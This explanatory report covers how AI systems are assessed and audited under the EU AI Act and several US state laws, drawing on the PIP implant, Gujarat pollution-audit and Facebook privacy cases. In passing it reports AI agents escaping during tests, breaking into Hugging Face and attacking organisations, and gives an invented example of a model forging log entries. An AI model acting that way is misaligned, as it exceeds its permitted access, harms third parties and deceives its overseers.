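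A notified body is an organisation, often a private company, that a national authority has approved to carry out conformity assessments. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, may need an assessment by one. The provider of a biometric system can choose internal control if it has fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications. Otherwise it must use a notified body. A provider would have to do so today because most of the standards don't exist.

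Providers of AI in Annex I products follow the conformity assessment procedure in the relevant product law. This often involves a notified body, but some of those laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it applies harmonised standards. The Digital Omnibus confirms that a manufacturer keeps this option when it adds high-risk AI to such a product, as long as the standards it applies also cover the AI Act's requirements.

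| Type of AI | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems | A notified body, or the provider if it has fully applied standards | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I products | Depends on the product law, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models | The provider, without a formal conformity assessment | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

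A notified body's certificate is better evidence than a company's declaration, but a breast implant scandal showed how much a notified body can miss. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, to audit its quality system, as EU law on medical devices required. In 2010 the French authorities found that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, had the PIP implants she received in 2008 removed. PIP was insolvent by then, so she sued TÜV for €40,000, as Brick Court Chambers' *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case* (2017) recounts.

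Schmitt argued that TÜV could have uncovered the fraud if it had visited without warning, tested the implants and examined PIP's business records, which might have shown what silicone PIP was buying. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general obligation to do any of these things, but that it had to take all necessary steps to meet its responsibilities once it had evidence that a device might not comply. Henderson Chambers' *Product Liability Alerter on Schmitt v TUV Rheinland* (2017) calls this a "duty to be alert".

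The court left national law to decide when a notified body that fails in its duties must compensate patients. A French court had already found TÜV liable in 2013, while every German court to consider the question had ruled in its favour, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*.

In *Schmitt*, the court interpreted a medical devices directive that the EU has since replaced, so the ruling doesn't define the duties of notified bodies under the AI Act. The Act gives them wider powers in some respects. If a notified body is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run adequate tests itself, and it can demand access to training data. It must also audit the provider periodically, but the Act doesn't expressly require surprise visits, so a provider could still deceive it by preparing for an announced visit, as PIP did.

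### How an authority reopens the question

Each EU country has market surveillance authorities, which police products after they go on sale. Under Article 80, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 80*, an authority that has "sufficient reason" to consider a system high-risk must evaluate the provider's classification of that system.

In Oster's case, a rejected applicant complains, and the authority asks for Oster's four-page assessment and for records from several employers. For most vacancies, the recruiters had opened only the first 20 of several hundred CVs. Oster replies that its customers were free to scroll down. The authority then reads the sales brochure, in which Oster promises to "find the people who will perform". The Act defines a system's intended purpose partly by its promotional material, so Oster can't rely only on the modest description in its assessment.

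The authority decides that the ranking materially influences who gets an interview. It also decides that the score is profiling because it uses personal data to predict performance at work, and profiling alone rules out the exemption. The authority orders Oster to comply with the high-risk requirements by a set date, and Oster can challenge the order in court.

The authority has still not found that the tool is unsafe or that it fails any particular requirement. Because recruitment tools go through internal control, Oster now assesses its own tool and signs its own declaration. The authority can check that work too, but it would have to open another evaluation.

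Under Article 80, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, a provider is subject to a fine if it misses the deadline or if the authority establishes that it misclassified the system to avoid the requirements. The article sets no fine for an honest mistake that the provider corrects in time. The provider's written assessment can therefore be useful evidence for either side, since careful reasoning suggests good faith, while four pages that never mention the score might suggest bad faith.

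The maximum fine for breaching a provider's main duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. If Oster's turnover is €12 million, it could pay at most €360,000, while a company with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €60 million. Giving an authority false information carries a separate fine. For many providers, redesigning a product and withdrawing it in the meantime may well cost more than a fine.

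Article 79 lets an authority intervene when a system presents a risk, even if the provider has declared it compliant. If the authority finds a breach, it can order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall the system within a deadline of no more than 15 working days. If the provider doesn't act, the authority can ban the system in its own country, and the ban extends to the rest of the EU unless another country or the Commission objects within three months. An authority can also require changes to a system that was correctly declared compliant but still endangers people.

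If a company had built the recruitment tool on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office would handle the case instead. The office supervises most such systems, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms. For AI in those platforms, it starts from the company's risk assessment and audit under the Digital Services Act. The office can inspect premises, fine companies and decide that a company has broken the Act. Under the Digital Omnibus, it can instead accept commitments from the company, make them binding and close the case, much like an American consent settlement. It can reopen the case if the company gave it incomplete or misleading information.

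### General-purpose models and the code of practice

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, do not need a declaration of conformity or a CE marking. Since August 2025, their providers have had to document the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Each provider first judges for itself whether it has met these obligations.

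A provider can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

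A company that signs the code promises to take the measures in it, but its signature doesn't show that it has done so. The recitals of the Digital Omnibus confirm that even full adherence creates no presumption of conformity. Only a harmonised standard could create that presumption, and the European Parliament notes that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models.

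Signing the code still has advantages. A signatory can justify its safety measures by citing a text that the Commission has assessed as adequate, while a company that doesn't sign must show that it complies by other means. The Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

If the Commission doubts that a provider complies, it can demand documents and information under Article 91. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. Under Article 93, it can require the provider to comply, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, under Article 101. The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini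 (2026).

### The Commission's first inquiries

The AI Office sent its first requests in late August. Some concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

Over the summer, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model attacked three organisations. Both companies had signed the code. On 6 November the Commission sent them further questions about the incidents. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked the whole picture and had learned of some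 cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. Even an honest company's report can therefore omit incidents it has not discovered.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps that month. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has therefore made no finding for or against either company.

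*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. But Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, a duty that would mean little if everything before release were exempt. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

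### The case for and against self-declaration

The main arguments for self-declaration are speed and cost. A company like Oster may update its software every few weeks, and waiting for an outside assessor before each significant change could delay improvements, including safety fixes. Fees would be hardest on small companies. Assessors are also scarce. The EU blamed the postponement partly on delays in setting up conformity assessment at national level. It is temporarily letting notified bodies that already work under certain product laws assess the AI in those products before the bodies obtain approval under the AI Act. If every recruitment tool needed a certificate, companies would face very long waits or many of the checks would be superficial.

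Self-assessment is open to the objection that the provider profits from a favourable answer. This conflict of interest is most troubling when a provider claims the exemption, because a wrong claim also removes a duty that could help expose it. Employers must tell job applicants when they use a high-risk system to help make decisions about those applicants. If Oster has classed its tool as not high-risk, that duty doesn't apply, and a rejected applicant may never learn that there was a score to complain about. Under internal control, the provider at least produces a signed declaration and a full technical file that an authority can test.

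Civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament argued in an open letter that the most demanding duties for general-purpose models depend on providers' self-declarations. According to Uuk's summary, they called on the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about matters such as computing power and evaluation results.

The Commission's unit for evaluating models had only 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure environments for testing advanced models itself, so it doesn't have to rely on providers' statements alone. The Digital Omnibus promises the AI Office "adequate resources" for enforcement, but leaves the amount to the EU's normal budget negotiations.

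## Outside audits and published reports as a defence to liability

An AI company sued over an injury may defend itself with an outside auditor's certificate or its own published safety report. The document might count for nothing, serve as one piece of evidence, or end the case, depending on the legal effect legislators and judges give it. A 2025 California bill would have let a private certificate defeat almost any injury claim, but the version that became law in 2026 only makes an audit relevant.

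### The ordinary test of reasonable care

Many injury claims against AI developers will rest on negligence. The injured person must show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the harm by that failure. California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care or skill.

Companies often argue that they followed industry practice. American courts accept this as evidence of reasonable care, but it doesn't normally settle the question. The best-known case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed the forecasts that had led other tugs to take shelter. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but a federal appeals court held the owner liable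 anyway. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new device, and that "Courts must in the end say what is required".

This reasoning fits AI rather well, because the industry's safety practices are new and a handful of companies invented most of them. Even if every developer tests its agents for a week before release, a court can still find that a careful developer would have tested for a month.

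Obeying regulations doesn't normally rule out liability either. Legislators usually set a minimum and may not have thought of the danger that injured the claimant. The main exceptions involve detailed official review. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court barred most state-law claims over the safety of a medical device that the Food and Drug Administration had examined closely before approving. In 1996 the court had let claims proceed over a device that the agency had cleared simply as equivalent to an older one. Both decisions depended on the wording of a federal statute, but the manufacturer got more protection where a public body had itself examined the product's safety.

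### From no effect to immunity

Suppose Tarn, the invented developer from earlier examples, sells hospitals an agent that merges duplicate patient records. During one merge, the agent deletes a note that a patient is allergic to penicillin. A doctor prescribes penicillin, and the patient spends three weeks in intensive care. An outside auditor had certified the agent four months earlier. But Tarn's test logs show that the agent lost notes in 6 of 2,000 trial merges, and that managers released the agent without fixing the problem. The patient sues Tarn for negligence.

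| Legal effect of the certificate | What the patient must prove | What Tarn gains |
|---|---|---|
| None | Lack of reasonable care, causation and harm | Nothing |
| Relevant evidence | The same | The jury can weigh the certificate against the test logs |
| Rebuttable presumption | The same, with enough evidence of carelessness to overcome the presumption | The court assumes that Tarn took care until she does so |
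| Affirmative defence | The same, but she still loses if Tarn proves the defence and no exception applies | Tarn can win even if it was careless |
| Immunity | That an exception applies, such as intentional misconduct | The court can dismiss the case without asking whether Tarn was careless |

An auditor's certificate may have no effect when liability doesn't depend on whether the company took reasonable care. For example, hiring an auditor is no defence to a penalty under SB 53 for breaking a published safety framework.

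The strength of a presumption depends on what it takes to rebut it. The patient needs evidence of carelessness in any negligence case, so a presumption that disappears once she produces the test logs would make her case only slightly harder. The presumption would matter more if the law required unusually strong evidence to rebut it, or if she had no logs and asked the jury to infer carelessness from the accident itself. The EU's presumption of conformity similarly shifts the work of producing evidence.

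The strength of an affirmative defence depends mainly on what the defendant has to prove. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defence to certain data-breach claims if their cybersecurity programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. The company has to prove that it conformed, and the claimant can bring experts to show that it didn't. A defence that only required proof that the company held a certificate would be very close to immunity, because the company could simply produce a copy.

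### How SB 813 lost its liability shield

SB 813 was a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep client records until March 2025, when its author, state Senator Jerry McNerney, turned it into an AI bill (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Under the new version, the Attorney General would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would be an affirmative defence to any claim except one for intentional misconduct.

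An analysis for the Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 813* (2025), called this "near total immunity". The bill protected everyone in the supply chain, so the patient in the Tarn example could have recovered nothing from Tarn or the hospital, however careless they had been. The analysis gave the example of a company that notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car then killed a pedestrian, the family would have no claim against the company or the developer.

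The committee's main objection was that a developer protected by a certificate would have little reason to do more than the certifier required, whereas one that can be sued has a financial reason to keep looking for dangers after release. A company using the product might even have a reason not to look, because a danger it never discovered couldn't be used to show that it caused harm intentionally.

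The analysis also criticised the certifiers, which would compete for customers and could do so by lowering their standards. The Attorney General would have to designate at least one certifier but could not modify a certifier's plan for assessing companies. Each applicant would also audit its own independence. Fathom, the organisation sponsoring the bill, thought that only a handful of bodies were likely to qualify, and said that it was one of them. It therefore had an obvious interest in making certificates valuable, though this doesn't show that it would have been a bad certifier.

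Supporters had a reasonable case. A group of academics and civil society experts argued that ordinary agencies struggle to regulate technology that changes quickly, and that independent experts could update safety standards faster. The bill also gave companies a strong reason to let outsiders examine their products, and negligence law alone may not give them one.

The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, replied that courts can already consider whether a company followed a good safety standard. If the certifier's standards were demanding, a company that met them would have a strong argument that it took reasonable care, even without the affirmative defence. The defence would therefore matter most when the standards were too weak to persuade a court. This seems to be the best argument against the original bill.

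McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care, and the committee approved the bill in April 2025 with no votes against. Unlike the defence, the presumption did not cover companies that only used a product, such as the hospital. A claimant could rebut the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. Tarn's test logs would probably have been enough, so the amendment removed most of the protection the defence had offered in practice.

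The next major version, from January 2026, would have created a state commission to designate independent verification organizations (IVOs), the new name for the certifiers. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses, in *SB 813* (2026), listed no liability provision in this version, although its passage on costs still mentioned the presumption, apparently left over from the earlier text. Without the shield, a company had much less to gain from a certificate, and TechNet, a technology trade group that had opposed the bill from the start, now complained that the scheme "lacks clear incentives".

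In June the bill changed again. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the commission would have written two sets of standards, one for meeting the minimum required by state law and another for systems that went well beyond it. A later draft, with the changes this committee had negotiated, contained the sentence on liability that is in the final law. By the end of August the legislature had dropped the commission and its standards and given the job of setting criteria for IVOs to the Government Operations Agency, which is part of the state administration.

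### What the signed law does

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the fact that an audit "has been performed" to a standard identified under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action" in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. The act therefore doesn't change what the patient must prove. Tarn can tell the jury about the audit, but the jury can give the test logs more weight.

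The provision may not change the outcome of many cases, since a competent audit would often be relevant anyway. Its main use may be to stop either side from overstating or understating an audit's importance. Tarn can't claim that the audit ends the case, and the patient will find it harder to argue that the jury should ignore it.

It mentions an audit but not a favourable result, so an audit can hurt the company that paid for it. If Tarn's auditor had warned that the agent lost notes, the patient could use the warning to show that Tarn knew about the danger.

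The act is less clear about which standards count. Earlier drafts referred to standards that the commission would publish, while the final act refers to standards "identified" under it. The agency's main task is to set criteria for IVOs, but in doing so it must identify and consider existing standards for auditing AI. A court may have to decide whether this is enough for the provision to cover an audit that follows one of those standards. The provision also applies only to cases about harm, so it doesn't obviously cover a suit in which the Attorney General seeks a penalty for breaking a safety framework.

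The act doesn't require any developer to hire an IVO or undergo an audit, and failing to meet a standard doesn't create liability by itself. The agency must state prominently on its website that publishing the criteria does not recommend or endorse any AI system. A developer that advertised its product as "California-approved" because an IVO had examined it would be misdescribing the law.

### Proposals and safe harbours in other states

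An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have protected developers of the most expensive models from liability for critical harms if they had published their own safety, security and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Critical harms included the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and $1 billion of property damage.

To win, an injured person would have had to prove that the developer acted intentionally or recklessly, or had not published the required reports. Recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a serious risk, which is much harder to prove than carelessness. Oddly, the bill would still have let a person hurt in a small accident sue for negligence, but not the families of 100 people killed by the same kind of failure.

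Unlike California's 2025 bill, Illinois's SB 3444 would not have protected reckless companies. But the California bill required an outsider to certify the product, while SB 3444 would have let a developer qualify for protection by publishing documents it wrote itself. A report can be complete and published on time while describing poor safeguards.

OpenAI at first supported SB 3444 but later disavowed it, and the bill did not become law. Illinois instead enacted SB 315, its audit law. OpenAI and Anthropic had both publicly supported SB 315 by July 2026, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted.

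Texas has enacted a narrower safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from liability if it takes certain steps. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying AI for certain purposes, such as unlawful discrimination or encouraging people to harm themselves. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce it. A company is not liable under the act if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with a recognised risk-management framework. The act names one such framework, the generative AI profile published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. The company is also not liable if it discovers the violation through testing, including deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave.

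Texas therefore rewards companies for looking for problems, whereas California's 2025 bill could have encouraged them to stop looking once they had a certificate. The federal profile is voluntary guidance with no official certificate, so a company that relies on it may have to prove in court that it substantially complied.

The Attorney General also can't sue if the company fixes a violation within 60 days of being notified and confirms this in writing, with supporting documents. That confirmation is the company's own assessment and has legal value, but the Attorney General can still dispute whether the company has fixed the violation.

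The Texas safe harbour doesn't protect a company from private negligence claims. If the patient lived in Texas, she would have no claim under the act, but she could still sue Tarn under ordinary negligence law and would have to prove the same things as before.

### Rules for auditors

A companion California law, AB 1405, will require auditors to register with the state before they sell or conduct certain AI audits. The law, as reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2029 to open the registry, but in September Newsom ordered the agency to finish the work by 1 December 2027. His order, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), also moved the deadline for the IVO criteria from January 2028 to 1 May 2027.

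The order tells the agency to act sooner, but registration still becomes compulsory on 1 January 2029. Unregistered auditors can still sell these audits for about thirteen months after the registry is due to open. A company that hires one in 2028 will not be breaking the law, but a buyer might reasonably ask why it didn't choose a registered auditor.

A registered auditor must not audit its own work or have a financial or business interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. It must not staff an audit with anyone who, in the previous twelve months, worked for the audited company in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Staff may not seek or accept a job with the company while working on its audit.

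An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company they had audited for a year after the audit, but the ban in the final law applies only during the audit. An auditor could therefore give a company a favourable report and ask it for a job days later. The wider rule against interests that impair independence might cover an obvious arrangement, but it would be hard to prove that an auditor was merely hoping for an offer.

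The auditor must report the scope and results of the audit, and any measures that would reasonably address the weaknesses it found. It must also disclose the audit's limitations, including material gaps in the evidence or access it had. Outsiders may find this disclosure the most useful part of the report. If Tarn's auditor never saw the logs of the trial merges, it should disclose that, and readers would know not to rely on its conclusion about lost notes.

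AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report to the company, but doesn't require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. The company may therefore be able to advertise a clean conclusion without showing the pages on limitations.

Licensed accountants can satisfy the rules on reports and independence by following their own professional standards. If the agency concludes that an accountant has broken the law, it must notify the state's accountancy board, which then investigates. The agency can investigate other auditors itself, remove them from the registry and refer them to the Attorney General.

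### Who pays the auditor

Both California laws let a company pay its own auditor. Under AB 1405, reasonable pay alone does not compromise the auditor's independence. SB 813 lets IVOs charge market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. An earlier draft of SB 813 would have barred IVOs from depending financially on the company, according to the texts in CalMatters. The final law bans only operational and management dependence, and requires IVOs to manage financial conflicts.

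The change was made for a practical reason. Someone has to pay for expensive technical work, and the state had not offered to. But a ban on result-based fees doesn't remove the pressure on an auditor that wants to be hired again. Suppose an auditor charges Tarn a flat $2 million each year. Tarn can't legally withhold the fee if it dislikes this year's report, but it can hire a different auditor next year.

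Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. CalMatters reported the remark in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows that an auditor can depend on the company under investigation for one of its main tools, as well as for fees. METR used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The model that METR used belonged to the same family as one involved in the attack. This does not prove that METR's conclusions were wrong, but readers should know about it when judging the report.

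### The annual audit in Illinois

From 2028, SB 315 will require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year and give it all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed what the auditor must include in its report:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with the act;
- any material departures from the act, with the reasons for them and, where applicable, recommendations for improvement;
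- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff responsibility for them;
- the names of the people involved in the audit, any conflicts of interest they have, and how the auditor manages such conflicts;
- the methods used and the kinds of information reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The Illinois Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency can obtain the full report, and the developer must publish a high-level summary. Illinois authorities therefore have access to much more information than California's do. An investigator can read about a departure from the act, see how the company explained it, and ask for the underlying documents.

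The first item comes closest to a legal finding, because the auditor has to judge compliance with the statute itself. But a developer can have "substantially complied" despite small violations, and the lead auditor certifies only the results of the audit. The Attorney General may look at the same facts and decide that the developer broke the law. If the case goes to court, the auditor's opinion may be useful evidence, but the judge has to interpret the act.

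### Why an opinion on controls does not decide legality

California's auditors will be further removed from judging legality, because SB 813 and AB 1405 define an audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems necessary for compliance. In June 2026, a draft of SB 813 defined one kind of audit as a check on whether an AI system "complies with applicable state law". The legislature replaced that definition in the final version, which also says that an IVO doesn't have to audit legal compliance to register.

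An internal control is a procedure that a company uses to prevent or catch mistakes. For example, Tarn requires a lawyer to review every safety incident within two days and decide whether the company has to report it to the state. An auditor picks 40 of last year's 300 incidents, finds that the lawyer reviewed all 40 on time, and concludes that the control worked.

One of the 40 was the episode in which a Tarn model forged log entries. The lawyer reviewed it the next morning, decided that it had not materially increased catastrophic risk, and closed the file. If a court later disagrees, Tarn broke the reporting law even though its control worked as designed. Conversely, if the lawyer had been away for a month and nobody had reviewed anything, the control would have failed, but Tarn would have missed a report only if something reportable had happened that month.

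Auditors also have to decide what the company's rules mean. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor who accepted OpenAI's reading of its framework would have found no missing safeguards, while one who accepted the Midas Project's reading might have reported a serious breach. An independent auditor who adopts the company's interpretation can therefore repeat the assumption that critics dispute.

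An audit is even less likely to defeat an injured person's claim. An auditor who examined Tarn's release process in January may not know that managers ignored the lost notes in March. The patient's case depends on that decision and on whether it caused her injury.

A good audit is still useful. A finding that Tarn's controls worked makes it less likely that Tarn was careless in certain ways, and a list of weaknesses can show a regulator where to look. But auditors can miss serious failures, as TÜV did at the breast implant manufacturer PIP.

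### California's proposals for compulsory verification

Newsom's order also asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on changing California's safety laws. It asked the Government Operations Agency to consider placing IVOs inside large developers' laboratories for regular audits, and having independent verifiers check the companies' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. The checks would follow standards that an IVO had judged adequate, which would give a private body considerable power to decide what counts as safe.

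After consulting four outside experts, the agency proposed a larger role for the state in its report. The state would set baseline standards, and companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed IVOs would turn the standards into testing procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings.

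Some of the proposals would make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lacked independence or expertise. According to CalMatters, the report also suggested that lawmakers consider letting officials assign auditors to companies. Tarn might still pay the fee, but it would have much less influence over the choice of auditor and could not replace one because it disliked the last report.

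Officials could also order a shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control of a model. The order would take effect at once, though the developer could challenge it in court. An auditor's findings might prompt such an order, but officials would decide whether to issue it.

None of these proposals is law. If the legislature passes them, companies may again ask for a liability shield, with a better argument than in 2025 because they would be passing compulsory tests against public standards. But a private auditor would still judge whether a particular model had passed, whereas in *Riegel* a public agency had examined the device itself.

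## How company assessments have fared when someone checked them

Economists have already tested one idea in California's proposals, that someone other than the company should assign the auditor, at factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Independent engineers remeasured the factories' pollution to see which auditors had reported it accurately. Other evidence on company-paid assessments is weaker. For Facebook and X, a private assessor and a public authority examined some of the same duties. For AI developers, outsiders can mostly only compare a company's promises with what it published.

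### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 Gujarat has required many highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the air and water, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. As safeguards, an audit firm can't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off auditors who file false reports.

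Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year trial with the regulator. It covered 473 factories, most of them in textiles. About half continued under the old system. For the other half, the researchers made four changes:

- they assigned each factory an auditor at random;
- they paid auditors a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of the work;
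- they sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings, without warning;
- in the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were closer to the engineers' readings.

The engineers also visited some factories under the old system to check the ordinary audits, which turned out to be very inaccurate. For particulates, such as soot and dust, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit, while the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of factories in a narrow band just below the limit, but the engineers found only 19% there. The researchers concluded that auditors were making up readings. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile factory, so some auditors may never have taken the measurements.

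Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was not. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time also reported more breaches in the factories that the researchers had assigned to them. This is perhaps the most useful result for AI, because it suggests that the same auditor can be much more or less reliable depending on who hires them and whether anyone checks their work.

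The published figures also allow a rough estimate of the share of breaches the auditors missed. Under the old system, about 44% of the engineers' readings across all pollutants were over the limit, and the auditors' share was 29 percentage points lower, so the auditors missed about 65% of breaches. The same calculation gives about 14% for the new system. Both estimates are net of any breaches the auditors reported in error.

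Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations in the factories under the new system, mainly because the dirtiest ones cut back. But the share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme pollution, so a factory slightly over the limit had little reason to change. Improved audits gave the regulator better information, but most factories that were breaking the law probably kept breaking it.

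The researchers introduced the changes together, so they could not measure the effect of each one. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped. If California let officials assign auditors but did not repeat any of the auditors' tests, it would copy only part of the experiment and might get much less than the 80% improvement.

### Facebook's privacy assessments

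In 2012 Facebook settled allegations by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, that it had misled users about sharing their data with apps their friends used. The order required Facebook to run a reasonable privacy programme and to have an independent professional certify every two years that the programme's controls were working well enough to give reasonable assurance of privacy.

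The accounting firm PwC gave Facebook a clean opinion three times. The third, in PwC's *Report of Independent Accountants*, covered the two years to February 2017. The privacy group EPIC (2018) obtained a redacted copy and pointed out that PwC had prepared it after the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica harvested the data of 87 million users.

PwC's wording helps explain how this could happen. PwC used "Company-specific criteria" to examine "Management's Assertion", Facebook's own statement that it had an effective privacy programme.

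PwC may also not have known how Facebook enforced its rules for app developers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) alleges that Facebook generally gave developers users' data without screening them first, relied on punishing those who broke its rules, and punished them less severely or more slowly if they were valuable to its business. It also alleges that Facebook never told its assessor about this practice. An honest assessor could have tested the controls Facebook described and still missed the problem. But if punishment was the main safeguard, a careful assessor should probably have asked how Facebook decided whom to punish.

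In a majority statement, the FTC (2019) said that Facebook had violated the 2012 order by letting financial considerations affect its enforcement. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in a settlement, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2020) described the violations as allegations when it considered the deal. The agency therefore disagreed with a private assessor after investigating for more than a year, but no trial established which was right.

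By then PwC had changed its view. In June 2019, while the FTC was still investigating, PwC gave Facebook a report on the next two-year period. According to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*, PwC wrote that it had been unable to finish its examination, but would otherwise have concluded that the controls were not effective enough. It seems more likely that PwC knew more, or looked harder, once the scandal was public than that Facebook's controls had become worse since 2017, because the government alleged that Facebook had enforced its rules inconsistently since 2012.

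The 2019 settlement barred future assessors from relying primarily on management's assertions. In *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment*, Protti (2021), a Facebook privacy executive, confirmed that the FTC had approved the new assessor and said the settlement had improved virtually every aspect of the company's approach to privacy. Yet the new assessor found gaps and weaknesses, according to MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*. If both accounts are right, Facebook's report got worse even though its privacy programme had improved. A critical report may therefore reflect how the assessor works more than any decline at the company.

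Google was in the same position as Facebook. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* recounts that PwC also cleared Google's privacy programme in 2012, while the FTC was pursuing the company for tracking Safari users, a practice a newspaper had exposed.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to undergo an independent audit every year, by an auditor the platform chooses. The auditor gives a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each duty, and a single "negative" makes the overall opinion negative.

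X, formerly Twitter, is the best test so far. Two auditors had already examined it when the European Commission fined it €120 million on 5 December 2025. This was the first non-compliance decision under the Digital Services Act, according to Pingen's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (2026). The SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025) lists three breaches: the deceptive design of X's blue tick, an advertising archive that was not transparent enough, and a failure to give researchers access to public data.

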